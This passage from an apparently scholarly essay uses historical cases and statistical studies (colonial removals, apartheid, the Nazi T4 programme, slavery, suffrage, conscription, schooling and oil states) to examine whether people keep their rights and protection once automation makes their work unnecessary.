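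Wolfe's best evidence is that white Americans, who wanted the labour of enslaved Africans and the land of Native Americans, defined the two races in opposite ways. One African ancestor could make a person black, which enlarged the enslaved workforce. Each non-Indian ancestor made a person count as less Indian, which reduced the number of people with a claim to land. Racism alone can't explain this difference, because both groups faced it.

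Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830 at the urging of President Andrew Jackson and southern states that wanted more land for cotton. The historian Claudio Saunt estimates that the United States set out to expel about 80,000 Native people from the east. Troops and contractors moved some 16,000 Cherokees, of whom perhaps 4,000 died. The Cherokees also lost their homes, their farms, and the self-government that treaties had promised them.

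The Cherokees had a written constitution and a newspaper, and many ran successful farms. They were unproductive only to the settlers, who gained nothing from Cherokee farming but could gain a great deal from Cherokee land. The Indian Removal Act of 1830 passed the House by only a handful of votes. A slightly different Congress might have rejected it, although settlers and the state of Georgia would probably have kept pressing for removal.

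Wolfe's critics think he separates land from labour too neatly. Robin D. G. Kelley (2017), in *The Rest of Us*, pointed out that settlers in South Africa wanted both Africans' land and their labour, so they pushed Africans off their farms partly to make them work for wages. Shino Konishi (2019) and other Indigenous scholars object that Wolfe's account leaves little room for what Indigenous people did and makes the outcome look inevitable.

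Australia only partly fits Wolfe's thesis. Cattle stations in the north depended for decades on Aboriginal workers, who usually lived on the station with their families and were paid very little or only in food and clothing. In 1966 an arbitration commission awarded these workers equal wages from the end of 1968. Many stations then dismissed them and moved their families off the land, as the thesis would predict. Historians dispute how much the ruling was to blame, because fences, trucks and helicopters were already replacing stockmen. But Aboriginal people's legal position was improving at the same time. The federal government opened social security to them on more equal terms in 1966, and a 1976 law let communities in the Northern Territory claim land. They gained rights as demand for their work fell, though many families had already lost their homes by then.

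### Removals in South Africa

The apartheid economy could not run without black workers, yet officials classified many black people as surplus. From 1960 to 1983 the government forcibly moved 3.5 million people, according to Overcoming Apartheid's *Forced Removals*. Officials sent many of them to the "homelands", poor and crowded reserves that the government planned to turn into separate states. The ministers and civil servants who made these decisions answered to an almost entirely white electorate.

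A South African government circular of 1967 stated that Africans were in white areas only to work, and should leave when they became unfit or "superfluous in the labour market". It listed the old, the disabled, widows and women with dependent children among the people to resettle. Africans stood to lose the right to live in a town, their homes and eventually their nationality. About eight million people lost their South African citizenship after the government declared four of the homelands independent.

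The main record of the removals comes from the Surplus People Project (2016), which researchers founded in 1979. Its household survey of 1980–81 is now public. In its 1983 report, *Forced Removals in South Africa*, the largest category was the 1,129,000 people removed from farms. Mechanisation explains much of this. Michael de Klerk's 1984 study of maize farming in the western Transvaal describes how combine harvesters replaced workers who had harvested by hand. Laurine Platzky, one of the project's leaders, estimated that two million people were still under threat of removal, according to Mail & Guardian's *Two million to face forced removal* (1985). At least half were farm labourers whom owners might evict once they were too old or sick to work. Some evicted farmworkers went to Beestekraal, where people received tents and toilets, according to a photograph caption in Google Arts & Culture's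 *Apartheid Land Removals*.

Farm removals made up about a third of the total, and economic value explains the others less well. The government moved more than 860,000 people under the Group Areas Act, which imposed racial segregation on towns. Many had jobs in the city and had to travel further to them afterwards. According to Overcoming Apartheid, the government carried out these removals to divide and control communities while organised resistance was growing. The government also cleared "black spots", land that black people occupied in areas it had reserved for whites. Cultural Survival reported that officials still had 75 to clear in April 1983. At Badplaas, 300 families whose community dated from the late nineteenth century refused to leave in January 1984. The government held back, perhaps because it feared bad publicity.

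Black workers' leverage eventually helped to end apartheid. Strikes spread from Durban in 1973, the government recognised black trade unions in 1979, and it repealed the pass laws, which controlled where Africans could live and work, in 1986. Elisabeth Wood argued in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) that sustained unrest by workers and the poor made apartheid so costly to business that white elites came to prefer a settlement. This supports the idea that being needed protects people. But the economy had needed black workers for most of a century before they got the vote, so being needed helped them only once they could organise.

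### The killing of disabled patients

The Nazi killing of disabled people is the clearest case of people's lives depending on their usefulness. In October 1939 Hitler signed a note, backdated to the first day of the war, that authorised doctors to kill patients they judged incurable. The note was never a law. His private chancellery ran the programme from Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin, the address that later gave it the name Aktion T4. By August 1941 its staff had killed 70,273 people in gas chambers at six centres, according to internal statistics in *The Extermination of Mentally Ill and Handicapped People Under National Socialist Rule* (Hohendorf, 2016).

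The economic argument for killing disabled people was older than the Nazi regime. In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a book that described some patients as "ballast existences" and complained about the cost of looking after them. Hohendorf also reports a survey from the early 1920s in which the head of a home for disabled children in Saxony asked parents whether they would accept a painless death for a child whom experts had declared incurable. Of those who answered, 119 said yes and 43 said no. Under the Nazis, school arithmetic problems used the cost of care. Mother Jones' *The Forgotten History of Disabled Children Under Nazism* gives an example that put the cost of a mentally ill person at 4 Reichsmarks a day.

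Selection began with a one-page registration form, which hospitals filled in without knowing its purpose. They had to report patients with certain diagnoses who did no work or only mechanical work, such as plucking horsehair. They also had to report everyone who had been in an institution for five years, patients who had committed crimes, and those who lacked German nationality or "blood". German History in Documents and Images' *T4 Registration Form (1939/1940)* notes that staff had to describe each patient's productivity in detail. Instead of vague answers such as "housework", they had to name the exact task and state whether the patient did it constantly or only at times. Three doctors then judged copies of the form without seeing the patient, and marked a red plus for death or a blue minus for survival.

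Many hospital staff understated how well their patients worked because they feared the authorities would take good workers away. In *Kinder und Jugendliche der Landesheil- und Pflegeanstalt Uchtspringe*, a thesis on children killed in the programme, Bremer (2024) notes that this understatement often amounted to a death sentence.

Historians could study the selection properly only after nearly 30,000 victims' files turned up in an archive of the East German secret police. *Zur bürokratischen Abwicklung eines Massenmords* (Hinz-Wessels, Fuchs and colleagues, 2005) uses these files to reconstruct the bureaucracy of the killings. A Heidelberg group including Maike Rotzoll and Gerrit Hohendorf analysed a random sample of 3,000 files. Fuchs and Rotzoll also compared 73 victims from the Uchtspringe institution with 52 of its patients whom the programme had passed over.

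The group concluded that a lack of productive work was the decisive criterion for who was killed. Long stays, heavy care needs and disruptive behaviour also raised the risk. The memorial page *Exclusion of adults* adds that patients who worked productively and independently survived most often, while those who glued bags or wove mats were in particular danger. Most victims were women, mainly because staff rated their capacity for work lower than men's. In practice, it made no difference whether an illness was hereditary, even though the regime justified its treatment of disabled people as necessary to protect German heredity.

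Bremer found a similar pattern among younger patients at Uchtspringe by comparing 232 whom the programme killed with 110 who survived it. For patients aged 11 to 21, work performance mattered most, almost regardless of behaviour. For children up to 10, the main criterion was whether staff thought they could be educated, which Bremer interprets as a forecast of their future work. The comparison covers only one institution, and its records are incomplete. Work gave limited protection. At least 27 of the survivors died at Uchtspringe after the gassings ended, and Bremer suspects deliberate killing. Three of the 27 had been rated as good workers in their files.

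These studies show which of the people the regime already despised were killed, but not why the killing took place. Some groups do not fit the economic pattern. Hohendorf reports that the organisers put off killing old people and war veterans for political reasons, although many of them must have been just as unable to work. Jewish patients could not save themselves by working. *Mentally ill citizens as victims of violation of physical integrity and extermination*, a study of patients from Bochum, describes a man whom officials deported because he was Jewish, not because he met the programme's criteria. In November 1943, during a severe labour shortage, the SS shot about 42,000 Jews at camps around Lublin, many of whom worked in its own factories.

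IHRA's *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust* (2023) attributes the killings to both racist and economic motives. The economic motives were real. The army and the SS took over emptied hospitals, and the programme's accountants kept collecting fees for dead patients. But Britain and the United States also had large asylums, a depression and enthusiastic eugenicists, and American states forcibly sterilised tens of thousands of people. Neither country organised mass killing, so the cost of care cannot fully explain what happened in Germany, which also had a dictatorship, a war and a government committed to racial purification.

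The programme was secret, but rumours spread. On 3 August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced it in a sermon. He asked what would become of injured workers and disabled soldiers if the state could kill people for being unproductive, which made the danger plain even to listeners with no relative in an asylum. Hitler ordered the gassings to stop on 24 August. Hohendorf attributes this to Hitler's fear of damaging morale in wartime. The Conversation (2023) says instead that the gassings stopped because the programme had met its quota of 70,000 victims, and that most of its staff then moved on to the extermination of the Jews. Both may be true, since Hitler had little to lose by stopping a programme that was almost finished. If the protest did matter, it was because Hitler needed soldiers and workers, some of whom had relatives in asylums.

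Public protest made the government more discreet about killing patients, but the killing continued. Hospital directors starved patients or gave them overdoses, often on their own initiative. The separate programme for killing disabled children raised its age limit and went on until the end of the war. Doctors from T4 also selected about 20,000 concentration camp prisoners who were killed in the same gas chambers. Pearce, in *Remembering the ‘Unwanted’ Victims*, puts the total at about 200,000 patients in Germany and Austria and at least 100,000 elsewhere in occupied Europe. About two thirds of the deaths in Germany and Austria therefore occurred outside the campaign that Hitler halted.

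### Valuable people without rights

Slaves and serfs did valuable work, but its value did not reliably protect them. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that the value of peasants' work could even lead to the loss of their freedom. In his account, free land, free peasants and a landowning class that does not work can't all exist together. Where land is plentiful, a free peasant can farm for himself, so a landlord would have to pay him nearly everything he produces. The landlord can live off the peasant's work only if the state stops the peasant from leaving.

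Russia was Domar's main example. As the state expanded south and east in the sixteenth century, peasants moved to the new land, and the nobles who served as its cavalry lost their workers. The government restricted peasants' movement step by step until the law code of 1649 bound them to their lords. Domar admitted that western Europe did not fit his theory. The Black Death had made labour scarce there too, but in England serfdom faded away.

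Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explained how both outcomes could occur in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). In their model a worker accepts a job if:

expected pay − cost of effort ≥ u − g

Here u is how well off the worker would be elsewhere, and g is how much worse the employer can make that alternative by force. An employer can get the worker to accept by paying more or by threatening more. Scarce labour makes each worker's output more valuable, which encourages employers to use force, as in Russia. But it also improves workers' alternatives, which makes force less profitable. The second effect may have been stronger where peasants could escape to towns that would take them in, as they often could in western Europe.

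The model implies that if machines made people's work worthless, one of the oldest motives for oppression would disappear, because nobody would gain by forcing them to work. In the United States in 1860, nearly four million people were slaves because their work was valuable. Their owners had a reason to keep them alive and equally good reasons to stop them from leaving, learning to read or organising.

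Enslaved people's material conditions sometimes improved when they became more valuable to their owners. While the Atlantic slave trade supplied new captives cheaply, many Caribbean planters worked people to death and bought replacements. Sasha Turner's *Contested Bodies* (2017) describes how planters in Jamaica took more interest in pregnancy and infant care once abolitionists threatened the supply. Some enslaved people received slightly better care because they had become harder to replace, but they gained no rights.

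### Why Britain ended its slave trade

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and began to free about 800,000 people in its colonies in 1834. If Britain gave up slavery while it was still profitable, then moral conviction can defeat a strong economic interest and is underrated in the obsolescence argument.

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that abolition suited British industry. In his account, the West Indian sugar economy declined after the American Revolution and suffered from overproduction, while British industry no longer needed protected colonies and wanted freer trade. Williams accepted that the abolition campaigners were sincere, but thought historians had greatly exaggerated their influence.

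Seymour Drescher disputed the economic history in *Econocide* (1977). He used trade figures to argue that the West Indies had become more important to Britain by the early nineteenth century, and that the slave economy was expanding into new territory such as Trinidad. On his account, Britain damaged a profitable business in large part because of mass opinion. In 1792 alone, campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures.

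In *West Indian Slavery and British Abolition* (2009), David Beck Ryden defended part of Williams's case with evidence that a glut of sugar had hurt planters just before 1807. This could explain their weak resistance when Parliament voted, but it doesn't explain the petitions fifteen years earlier or what Britain spent afterwards. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. Drescher seems to have the stronger argument about profit. Self-interest still mattered, since Parliament paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. A large revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32 had also made slavery look dangerous to keep.

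Most British petitioners stood to lose very little from abolition, and they had influence over Parliament that enslaved people lacked. The case therefore shows that people with power may make bearable sacrifices for people without it if somebody organises them. It does not show what they would do if they lost their own influence.

### What cases chosen for their outcome can show

Historians study the Clearances and T4 because terrible things happened, and a collection of cases that all end in harm cannot show how often a loss of economic value leads to harm. Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, demonstrated this problem using the claim that developing countries grew faster when they repressed their workers. The claim fit the handful of successful Asian economies that people usually cited, but the pattern largely disappeared when she included other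 countries.

Britain's handloom weavers became poor when power looms took over their work, but they kept the legal rights they had, so a collection of atrocities would leave them out. Their number fell from about 240,000 around 1820 to fewer than 50,000 by 1850. Their wages collapsed, and Parliament rejected their pleas for a minimum wage. But the government did not expel them, and nobody wanted their land or regarded them as an inferior race.

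This suggests that people's low economic value mostly removed an obstacle to harming them for other reasons. Sheep farmers wanted Highland valleys, settlers wanted Cherokee land, and the South African and German governments had racial programmes. Usefulness also affected which harm people suffered, and sometimes who suffered it. Kelp workers had to stay where they were until kelp lost its value, and patients who could do skilled work survived more often than others in the same hospital. Low value came closest to being a motive in T4, because the killers cared about the cost of food and beds.

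It can still matter a great deal whether people are in the way of something others want. Kulveit and colleagues warn that machines could outbid people for land and energy. Sheep farmers outbid Highland tenants for land in a similar way. If machines did this, whether people came to harm would depend heavily on who else wanted what they had, and on whether they could defend it by law or by vote.

The four cases are poor guides on that last point, because in every one the victims were a minority or had no political rights. Highland tenants and black South Africans could not elect the people who ruled them, Native Americans were mostly not citizens, and the patients lived under a dictatorship. A whole electorate that lost its economic value would start from a much stronger position, provided it kept the vote. South Africa gives one reason for caution. Coloured men in the Cape, as the government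 classified people of mixed descent, had voted alongside whites for generations. In 1956 the government took them off the common roll, after enlarging the Senate to get the majority it needed, while the economy still depended on their work. The crofters of 1886 are the nearest example of voters who kept their rights without being much needed, but they were a small group in a country where almost everyone else still worked.

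## Statistical studies of how votes, schools and welfare spread

Statistical studies avoid one weakness of the historical cases, because they include countries and years in which rights and welfare did not expand. Economists and political scientists have used them to ask why rulers gave ordinary people the vote, taxed the rich and paid for schools. If rulers made these changes because they needed ordinary people, the changes should have been larger, or come sooner, where the need was greater.

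What a government needs from its people also matters. It stops needing skilled workers once machines can do their work, but it still needs people not to riot until machines can also keep order.

### Revolutions abroad and votes at home

Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. This is hard to test because a successful concession prevents the revolution that researchers would count. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, instead counted revolutions in other countries, from which rulers and their opponents could learn what might happen at home. They listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 major ones for their main analysis.

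For 12 Western European countries, they estimated how the share of men with the vote changed from year to year. Their equation, slightly simplified, is:

share with the vote = θ × last year's share + β × revolutions abroad + other influences

They found that θ was about 0.93 and β nearly 2, so one more revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. They put the long-run effect at around 30 points, roughly 2 ÷ (1 − 0.93). That figure applies only if the extra revolution recurs every year, because in this equation the effect of a single one fades.

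Aidt and Jensen also found that an extra revolution abroad raised a country's odds of passing a major reform that year by 75%. A country with a 4% chance of reform in an ordinary year would then have a chance of about 7%. The effect was smaller but still present when they added countries from eastern and southern Europe, for a total of up to 21 countries.

Denmark shows how this could work. In March 1848, as revolution spread across central Europe, King Frederick VII promised a restless crowd outside his palace that he would extend the vote to more people, and he signed a new constitution the following year.

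Liberal ideas could have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. To check this, Aidt and Jensen counted how many of some 370 prominent liberal writers and politicians came from each country and were alive in each year. This number had no clear effect on the franchise, and controlling for it did not weaken the effect of revolutions. Revolutions also had a larger effect on nearby countries than on distant ones. These results don't prove that fear caused the reforms, but unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result.

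Income, schooling and industrialisation mostly had no detectable effect on the franchise in the same study. That counts against the idea that elites gave men the vote simply because a modern economy needed their work. Countries at war gave the vote to about three or four percentage points more men, but war did not clearly affect the timing of major reforms.

The effect of revolutions was weaker in more unequal countries, perhaps because elites there feared redistribution and preferred repression. Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model predicts the opposite, but in that model the elite cannot choose repression. This difference matters because automation could both increase inequality and make repression easier.

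Not everyone accepts that fear of revolt was the main cause. Von Knebel (2026) points out in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on automation and democracy, that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. However, gun ownership today is a poor measure of how frightened European governments were in 1848, and Aidt and Jensen's measure is much more relevant. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* also reports a link between the threat of revolution and democratic change in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2007.

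### Which protesters won democracy

If being needed gives people power, protests by workers who can shut down an economy should succeed more often than other protests. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, recorded which social group dominated each major movement against a government from 1900 to 2006. Democracy was most likely to follow movements dominated by industrial workers. There was weaker evidence that movements led by the urban middle class led to democracy, and peasant movements rarely did.

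Workers may simply have protested when governments were already about to fall. *Who Revolt?*, another version of the study with data up to 2012, tests for this, and the result for industrial workers is particularly robust.

It is less clear that the workers won because employers needed them. Peasants grew the food, so their societies could hardly do without their work either. Unions, social democratic parties and contacts with labour movements abroad helped industrial workers act together. They may also have wanted democracy more than peasants did. Dahlum and colleagues compare Tunisia, where organised labour belonged to a broad coalition during the Arab Spring, with Egypt, where urban professionals dominated the movement. Only Tunisia became a democracy, but its president seized sweeping powers in 2021 and its large trade union federation did not stop him.

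Unions grew out of workplaces, where people met every day and shared an employer. In a world without work, people would lose the place where workers have most often learned to organise, as well as the power to strike. They could organise in other ways, as the Highland crofters did with their rent strikes, but Dahlum and colleagues' data give less reason to expect success.

### Conscription and taxes on the rich

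Governments that fought with mass armies needed millions of ordinary men. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that this led people to demand higher taxes on the rich, to share the burden of war more fairly. In *Taxing the Rich* (2015), they quote David Lloyd George, then Britain's chancellor, making a similar argument in 1914. He said that with millions volunteering to risk their lives, men who could not volunteer would not begrudge giving up a fair share of their possessions.

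*Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012) used two centuries of inheritance tax records to test whether taxes rose with mass mobilisation for war or with wider voting rights. It relied on difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in countries that experienced an event with the change over the same years in countries that did not. Mass mobilisation was very strongly linked to higher inheritance taxes, while wider voting rights had little link to them. The same researchers found a similar pattern in the top rates of income tax in 20 democracies since 1800, according to the Cato Institute's review, *Taxing the Rich*. In advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War, the top rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63%, according to the New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*.

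The economist Juliana Londoño Vélez similarly concluded that war rather than democracy had produced progressive income tax in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She counted a war as one of mass mobilisation if more than 2% of the population served.

Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and conclude that mass warfare raises taxes on the rich only when elites lack the resources to prevent it. They argue that the poor want compensation for fighting, while the rich want lower taxes because they expect the war to destroy some of their wealth. On this view, people win concessions only when they have a service to withhold and the elite is too weak to refuse. An elite that owned most of an automated economy would be much harder to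 force into concessions.

A government that taxes the rich can also spend the money on war instead of welfare. The vote may have had more effect on spending than on taxing the rich. Aidt's *Democratization and the Size of Government* found that wider voting rights in Western Europe between 1820 and 1913 went with higher public spending per person, although the effect seems to have varied widely between countries.

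### Better weapons for rulers

In the formal models, people lose most when a revolt can no longer succeed. Weapons offer a way to study this, because a government with machine guns needs fewer soldiers to defeat a crowd than a government with muskets does. In *Jumping the Gun*, Hariri and Wingender (2023) traced the spread of 29 military technologies, from small arms to combat helicopters, across all independent countries from 1820 to 2010.

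Simply comparing countries' weapons with their levels of democracy would mislead, because a dictator who expects an uprising may buy more weapons. The researchers instead predicted each country's weapons from those that other countries had adopted, giving more weight to nearby countries. This instrumental-variable method requires that other countries' weapons affect a country's democracy only by changing which weapons its own government has. It fails if, for example, weapons abroad also make war more likely and war changes the government.

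Each year, the chance of becoming a democracy was about 1.3 percentage points lower in the best-armed autocracies than in the worst-armed, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*. If, for example, the yearly chance were 2% in badly armed autocracies and 0.7% in well-armed ones, about 45% of the badly armed autocracies would become democracies within 30 years, compared with 19% of the well-armed ones. Richer countries were still more likely to democratise, but weapons had spread faster than wealth, and a poor government today can buy arms that are only a few decades old.

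Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023) rechecked the analysis in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*. The main results largely held when they gave newer weapons more weight and when they left out one country, decade or region at a time. They were less sure about the evidence that the instrument works. In their own tests, it appeared somewhat related to income, trade and war, though they lacked the computing power to run the fullest version.

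The result supports the models' emphasis on force. But every weapon in the data still needed people to use and maintain it, so the rulers in the study needed fewer soldiers but still needed some. Extending the finding to automated weapons is reasonable, but the data are not enough to estimate how much larger the effect would be.

### What governments wanted from schools

Schooling is probably the best test of whether employers' need for workers led to better treatment. In *Das Human-Kapital* (2006), the economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav argued that industrialists came to support public education because new machinery worked best with skilled workers. A single employer had little reason to pay for schools, since the pupils might work for a competitor, but industrialists as a group could gain from tax-funded schools, even if education eventually reduced their social dominance.

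Galor and Moav tested this with the House of Commons vote on England's Education Act of 1902, which helped create a national system of secondary schools. As the theory predicts, members of Parliament were more likely to support the act if they represented areas where industry used more skilled labour. But this is a single vote, and the act was also about religion. It gave local tax money to church schools, which outraged most of the Liberal party and Protestants outside the Church of England. Many working men could also vote by 1902, so some members may have been trying to please parents who wanted better schools.

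The political scientist Agustina Paglayan studied 109 countries over 200 years in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) and found that becoming a democracy had little or no average effect on primary school enrolment. State primary schooling typically began almost a century before democracy did. In about three quarters of the countries, most children already had access to it when democracy arrived.

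Her next paper, *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), explains why undemocratic governments built so many schools. Primary schooling tended to expand after civil wars in Europe and Latin America. She argues that mass violence convinced elites that neither force nor concessions would keep order for long, so they turned to schools to teach children obedience. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the central government expanded schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. It would have had little reason to favour those provinces if it had wanted to reward loyalty or train workers. Paglayan also argues from the government's aims for the schools that they were not a concession to the rebels.

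Kulveit and colleagues cite Paglayan's 2022 work for the claim that public education and broad political participation can be seen as necessary responses to the state's dependence on its citizens. Her results support only a narrow version of this claim. The governments she studied depended on people's obedience and built schools when they feared losing it. She did not find that they built schools because they needed educated workers or in response to what people wanted. Her findings also don't support the claim about political participation, since much of the schooling she describes was meant to make people accept governments they had not chosen.

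The two explanations lead to different predictions about automation. If governments fund schools mainly to supply employers with skills, funding should fall as those skills lose their value. If they fund them mainly to prevent rebellion, schools could survive the end of work and close only when rulers found a cheaper way to keep order. Those schools might do little for their pupils' freedom. Both motives have probably played a part in most countries, along with religion, nationalism and parents' ambitions for their children.

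### Whether democracy can outlast its causes

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI and its governance, argued in 2021 that automation could undo the spread of democracy that industrialisation had made possible. Democracy was rare for about 5,000 years after the first states appeared, and became common only in the last 200. He draws on Acemoglu and Robinson to explain the timing. Landowners had good reason to fear poor voters, who could divide up their land. Factory owners had less to fear from them, because a factory is harder to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also gained from educated workers, and had more to fear from crowded cities and conscripts with military training.

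On Garfinkel's account, full automation would reverse most of this. People would lose their leverage, and elites would have more to lose from democracy. If most people lived on welfare payments while a few lived on investments, voters would have good reason to demand radical redistribution, and the few could no longer say they had earned their wealth by working. Garfinkel admitted that theories of democracy's rise are very hard to confirm, but he thought it more likely than not that democracy would decline greatly over the long run.

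Von Knebel adds that democracies have survived partly because they outperformed their rivals, and that AI could erase each of their advantages. Democracies may be more inventive, but that would matter less if machines did most of the inventing. Central planners in the Soviet Union could not process enough information to run an economy well, but AI might let future dictators do better. Democracies have also tended to win their wars, perhaps because they choose them more carefully and have more motivated soldiers, but motivation would matter little in an automated army.

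Some of these advantages were uncertain to begin with. Von Knebel cites a study of 132 countries over 37 years that found autocracies less innovative, and two others that found no such link. The evidence on growth is better. He cites research by Acemoglu and others which found that becoming a democracy raised national income by about 20%, but researchers do not know how much of that gain came through people's work. Automation might remove a gain that came through better schools and health, while one that came from fairer courts or less corruption could remain.

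Garfinkel and von Knebel both use the causes of democracy to reason about its future, but democracy may outlast its causes, just as a language can survive the fall of the empire that spread it. Democracies also create parties, courts and expectations that did not exist when elites first decided whether to share power, and these may help democracy last.

In *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, the political scientist Carles Boix partly agrees with Garfinkel about the past. He argues that the unskilled, badly paid factory work of the nineteenth century left societies too unequal for full democracy. In his account, mass production then required more skilled workers, which raised wages, narrowed the gap between classes and made universal suffrage possible. The dates do not fit very well, because France and Germany let nearly all men vote well before the assembly line, and the French reform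 came in the revolutionary year of 1848.

Boix is more optimistic. He expects today's incomes, which are 10 to 15 times higher than at the start of industrialisation, to soften the political impact of automation. But he also warns that politicians may become less accountable to voters.

The best-known evidence that wealth protects democracy comes from Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi's *Modernization* (1997), which covered 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They found that economic growth did little to bring democracy about but a great deal to preserve it. No democracy had fallen in a country with an income per person above $6,055 (in 1985 dollars), Argentina's level in 1975. Thirty-two democracies had spent a combined 736 years above that line, while 39 of the 69 below it had failed.

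Przeworski's explanation is that people in rich countries have too much to lose. If the losers of an election are comfortable, taking power by force would improve their lives only a little, and they could lose nearly everything if they failed. This would also apply to the owners of an automated economy, perhaps more strongly, because they would be so rich that high taxes would hardly affect how they lived.

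A record of 736 years without a failure does not rule out a sizeable long-run risk. If rich democracies had a 0.4% chance of failing each year, such a record would still occur about one time in 20, and nearly one in five of these democracies would fail within 50 years.

Turkey and Hungary may be exceptions to Przeworski's finding that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had failed. Both were richer than that, and during the 2010s the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates how democratic countries are, reclassified them as electoral autocracies, meaning countries that hold multiparty elections under unfair conditions. Whether they count as failed democracies depends on the definition, because Przeworski's data mainly recorded whether governments could lose power in contested elections. Poland, which has a similar income to Hungary's, moved some way in the same direction before its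 voters removed the governing party in 2023.

Von Knebel reports a 2021 study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, which found that higher incomes helped democracies avoid becoming more autocratic but did not help them stop the process once it had started. Only about a fifth of the democracies that began to decline avoided a complete breakdown. These findings give less reason to hope that a rich society would notice the danger and correct its course.

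These findings are hard to apply to automation for a more basic reason. In the democracies that Przeworski and Limongi studied, a high national income meant that most people earned good wages and had spent years at school. An automated economy could have a very high income per person while most people earned almost nothing. If democracy survives in rich countries because the rich have little to gain from a coup, it might survive in an automated economy too. But if it survives because millions of educated people have money and can disrupt the economy, average income would be a very misleading guide to whether democracy would last.

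### Why the data cannot settle the matter

Every society in these studies needed most of its people to work, and an invented example shows why this is such a problem. Let N stand for how much a state needs its people, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely, and measure people's protection out of 100. Here are two theories:

- Protection = 60 + 40 × N
- Protection = 10 + 90 × N

Both theories predict full protection when N is 1. If N never fell below 0.9 in any society on record, their predictions for those societies would never differ by more than 5 points, and errors in measuring democracy or welfare could easily hide a gap that small. But if N fell to 0, people would keep 60 points of protection under the first theory and only 10 under the second. Protection also may not fall in a straight line with N. It could hold steady for a long time and then collapse once N fell below some level,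 and we could not foresee that collapse even with a perfect estimate from past data.

Governments also tend to need the same people in several ways at once. The men who fought in the First World War worked in the factories before and after it, paid taxes and increasingly had the vote. So even when a study shows that taxes on the rich rose after mobilisation, it is hard to tell what would have happened if the same governments had needed soldiers but not workers.

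The decline of mass armies is a partial exception, because many rich democracies stopped needing most men as soldiers while still needing them as workers. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and France and Germany later suspended conscription. A writer for FEE, an American libertarian organisation, concludes from Scheve and Stasavage's book that heavy taxes on the rich will not return, because modern warfare has made mass mobilisation obsolete. The war in Ukraine suggests that it was premature to call mass mobilisation obsolete, but top tax rates did fall. The top American rate was 94% at the end of the Second World War and is now 37%.

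However, men did not lose the vote when armies stopped needing them, and welfare states kept growing. Public social spending in OECD countries rose from roughly 15% of national income in 1980 to about 20% in 2019, partly because populations aged. So the rich benefited when the military need for ordinary people largely disappeared, but most people kept their rights and pensions. This is mildly encouraging, though the same people were still doing nearly all the work and paying most of the taxes.

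## Comparing states funded by oil with states funded by taxpayers

Oil-rich states are the closest real examples of governments that can fund themselves without most of their people's work. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, brings in most of the Saudi government's revenue with about 75,000 employees in a country of some 35 million people. If the government neglected its schools, it would lose some future income, but far less than a government funded by income tax would. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues, as well as Drago and Laine, use such "rentier states" as a precedent.

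The economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the idea in a 1970 essay on Iran. He observed that a government living on payments from abroad could expand without taxing its citizens, which made it more independent of them and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers turned this into the slogan "no representation without taxation", as Benjamin Smith and David Waldner describe in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*.

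Oil money replaces taxes, but a ruler still needs people to serve as officials, police and soldiers. Many oil states were also poor monarchies or recent colonies when the oil money arrived, so they differ from other states in ways unrelated to revenue. Researchers have argued for 25 years about how to separate the effects of oil from those of that history.

### Whether oil hinders democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later, after he allowed for differences in income and religion. An increase of one standard deviation in oil reliance was associated with a drop of about half a point on a ten-point scale of democracy. Ross suggested three reasons: low taxes and generous spending reduce people's demand for a say in government,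 oil money pays for stronger security forces, and wealth from oil does not bring the schooling and skilled jobs that help people organise. All three could apply to a government funded by AI.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They suspected that researchers who compared countries with one another had confused cause and effect. A badly governed country attracts little other industry, so weak institutions may cause dependence on oil. They therefore followed countries over time, with data from 1800 to 2006. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of the 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. It tended to rise in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

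Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion about recent decades. They objected that studying only oil countries cannot show how oil affected them. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised further and faster. Most of the two centuries of data were also uninformative, because no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949.

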